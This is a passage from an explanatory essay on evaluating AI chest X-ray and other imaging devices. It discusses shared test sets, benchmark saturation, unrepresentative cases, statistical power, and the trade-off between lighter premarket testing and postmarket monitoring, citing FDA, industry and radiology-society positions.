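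These controls deal with leaks, but a pool of old X-rays from 20 volunteer hospitals still doesn't meet Nessler and colleagues' other condition, that test data be randomly sampled from the intended patients after training. A network that keeps collecting X-rays could come much closer, because the institute could wait until a company had frozen its model and then use only X-rays taken afterwards. If each of the 20 hospitals takes 100 chest X-rays a day, together they would collect the 2,700 needed for a test in less than two days, though labelling them would take longer.

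### Saturated tests and unrepresentative cases

A test is saturated when nearly every product scores close to the maximum, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists saturation as a problem with public benchmarks, along with unrepresentative cases and contamination through general-purpose models.

When nearly all products score close to the maximum, a shared test can no longer rank them well, but it can still serve as a pass mark. If every collapsed-lung product really does catch 98% of cases, that is a good result. But scores would also rise if the cases were too easy or companies had tuned their products to them, and a regulator can't tell which has happened from the scores alone. It would help to retest the products on new cases from other hospitals, because if a product's score holds up there, the improvement is probably real.

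A hospital choosing between two very good products needs a much larger test. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 98% sensitivity from 99%, researchers would need about 2,300 diseased cases for each product, or somewhat fewer if both products analyse the same cases. The institute could add difficult cases to reveal differences, but it should report the results on those cases separately, because a combined score would no longer reflect performance on ordinary patients.

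An unrepresentative shared test set may do more harm than an unrepresentative private one. A company that tests only at teaching hospitals can lead buyers to misjudge its own product, but a national test set drawn only from teaching hospitals would lead them to misjudge every product. It would also give companies a reason to improve their software for those hospitals even if it then works less well elsewhere. The eye products in both the English and Tanzanian comparisons ranked in a different order in each, so a single national test can't identify the best product for every clinic.

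The institute can reduce this risk by taking test data from many kinds of hospital and publishing results for each kind and for each level of severity. Hospitals could then reweight the results to match their own patients. Manufacturers should also be allowed to submit additional tests, for example if their product is meant for children and the shared set contains only adults. They would have to include the shared result with any additional tests, which would discourage them from replacing a poor score with a better one.

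### Lighter tests before approval and monitoring afterwards

A rival proposal would leave the manufacturer's test largely as it is and rely more on monitoring after a product goes on sale. Innolitics quotes the FDA as considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in return for more monitoring. The agency mentions repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift (a gradual decline in performance).

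Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a test before approval measures one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and that the cost of early evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics is hardly neutral, since its income comes from device makers and its representative asked the FDA for this exchange at a public meeting in November 2024. But its point about unpredicted failures is right, and a shared test set can miss them just as any other test before approval can.

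The American Hospital Association suggested, in comments on an earlier FDA request, that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to 24x7.

Monitoring can work quickly for a common condition. Suppose the invented company advertises a sensitivity of 90% and the true figure is 77%. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day will see about 50 collapsed lungs in a week, which gives it roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The radiologists' reports provide a reference standard at little extra cost, except for the thin rims of air they overlook. A company's choice of test cases doesn't affect this result, because the cases are the hospital's own patients.

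If a hospital monitors the software by having independent clinicians review a random sample of 200 outputs, the sample will include only about 15 collapsed lungs. With so few, it is hard to tell a true sensitivity of 77% from one of 90%. To measure sensitivity more precisely, the hospital has to look specifically for collapsed lungs, including those the software didn't flag.

Monitoring for drift has a more serious limitation, because it compares a product only with its own past performance. If software catches 77% of collapsed lungs both on its first day and a year later, it hasn't drifted, so the monitor will raise no alarm even though the advertised figure was always wrong. Repeating the original benchmark doesn't help if its cases were too easy, because the software will score 90% again. These methods can detect a faulty update or the effect of a new X-ray machine, but they can't correct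 for a favourable choice of test cases unless someone also measures the software's sensitivity on ordinary patients.

For a condition that affects one patient in 200, the same hospital would need about 100 days to see 50 cases. If the software works without a radiologist, nobody reads the images afterwards, so the hospital itself has to pay for the reference standard. The delay can also harm patients. At a sensitivity of 77% instead of 90%, the software leaves about one more collapsed lung a day unflagged at this hospital, and the total rises if many hospitals buy the software before anyone has checked it.

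Some of that harm is avoidable if each hospital tests the software on its own recent X-rays before using it. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter, or professional standard, for imaging AI, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). Awesome Capital's *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026) reports that the standard calls for local testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. A local test shows how well the software works with the hospital's own machines and patients, which a national test cannot do. But a small hospital may not have enough staff or cases to run one, and if 200 hospitals each test the same product, they repeat much of the work that one institute could do for all of them.

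It is also uncertain whether manufacturers would accept monitoring in exchange for an easier test before approval. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in real use, AdvaMed and several companies opposed universal monitoring requirements. Industry groups told the agency that existing controls were enough (also covered in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). A company that gets the easier test and then successfully resists monitoring would benefit from both. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has long had guidance allowing later data to fill gaps in early evidence but has been reluctant to use it, and that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

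Cheaper entry also makes it more attractive to try selling a poor product. In the earlier example of a company with worthless software, a 10% chance of discovery deterred the company only if discovery would cost it more than $200 million. If monitoring raised that chance to 80%, the threshold would fall to $25 million. A request to update the instructions would cost the company far less than that, so the FDA would have to be willing to take the product off the market.
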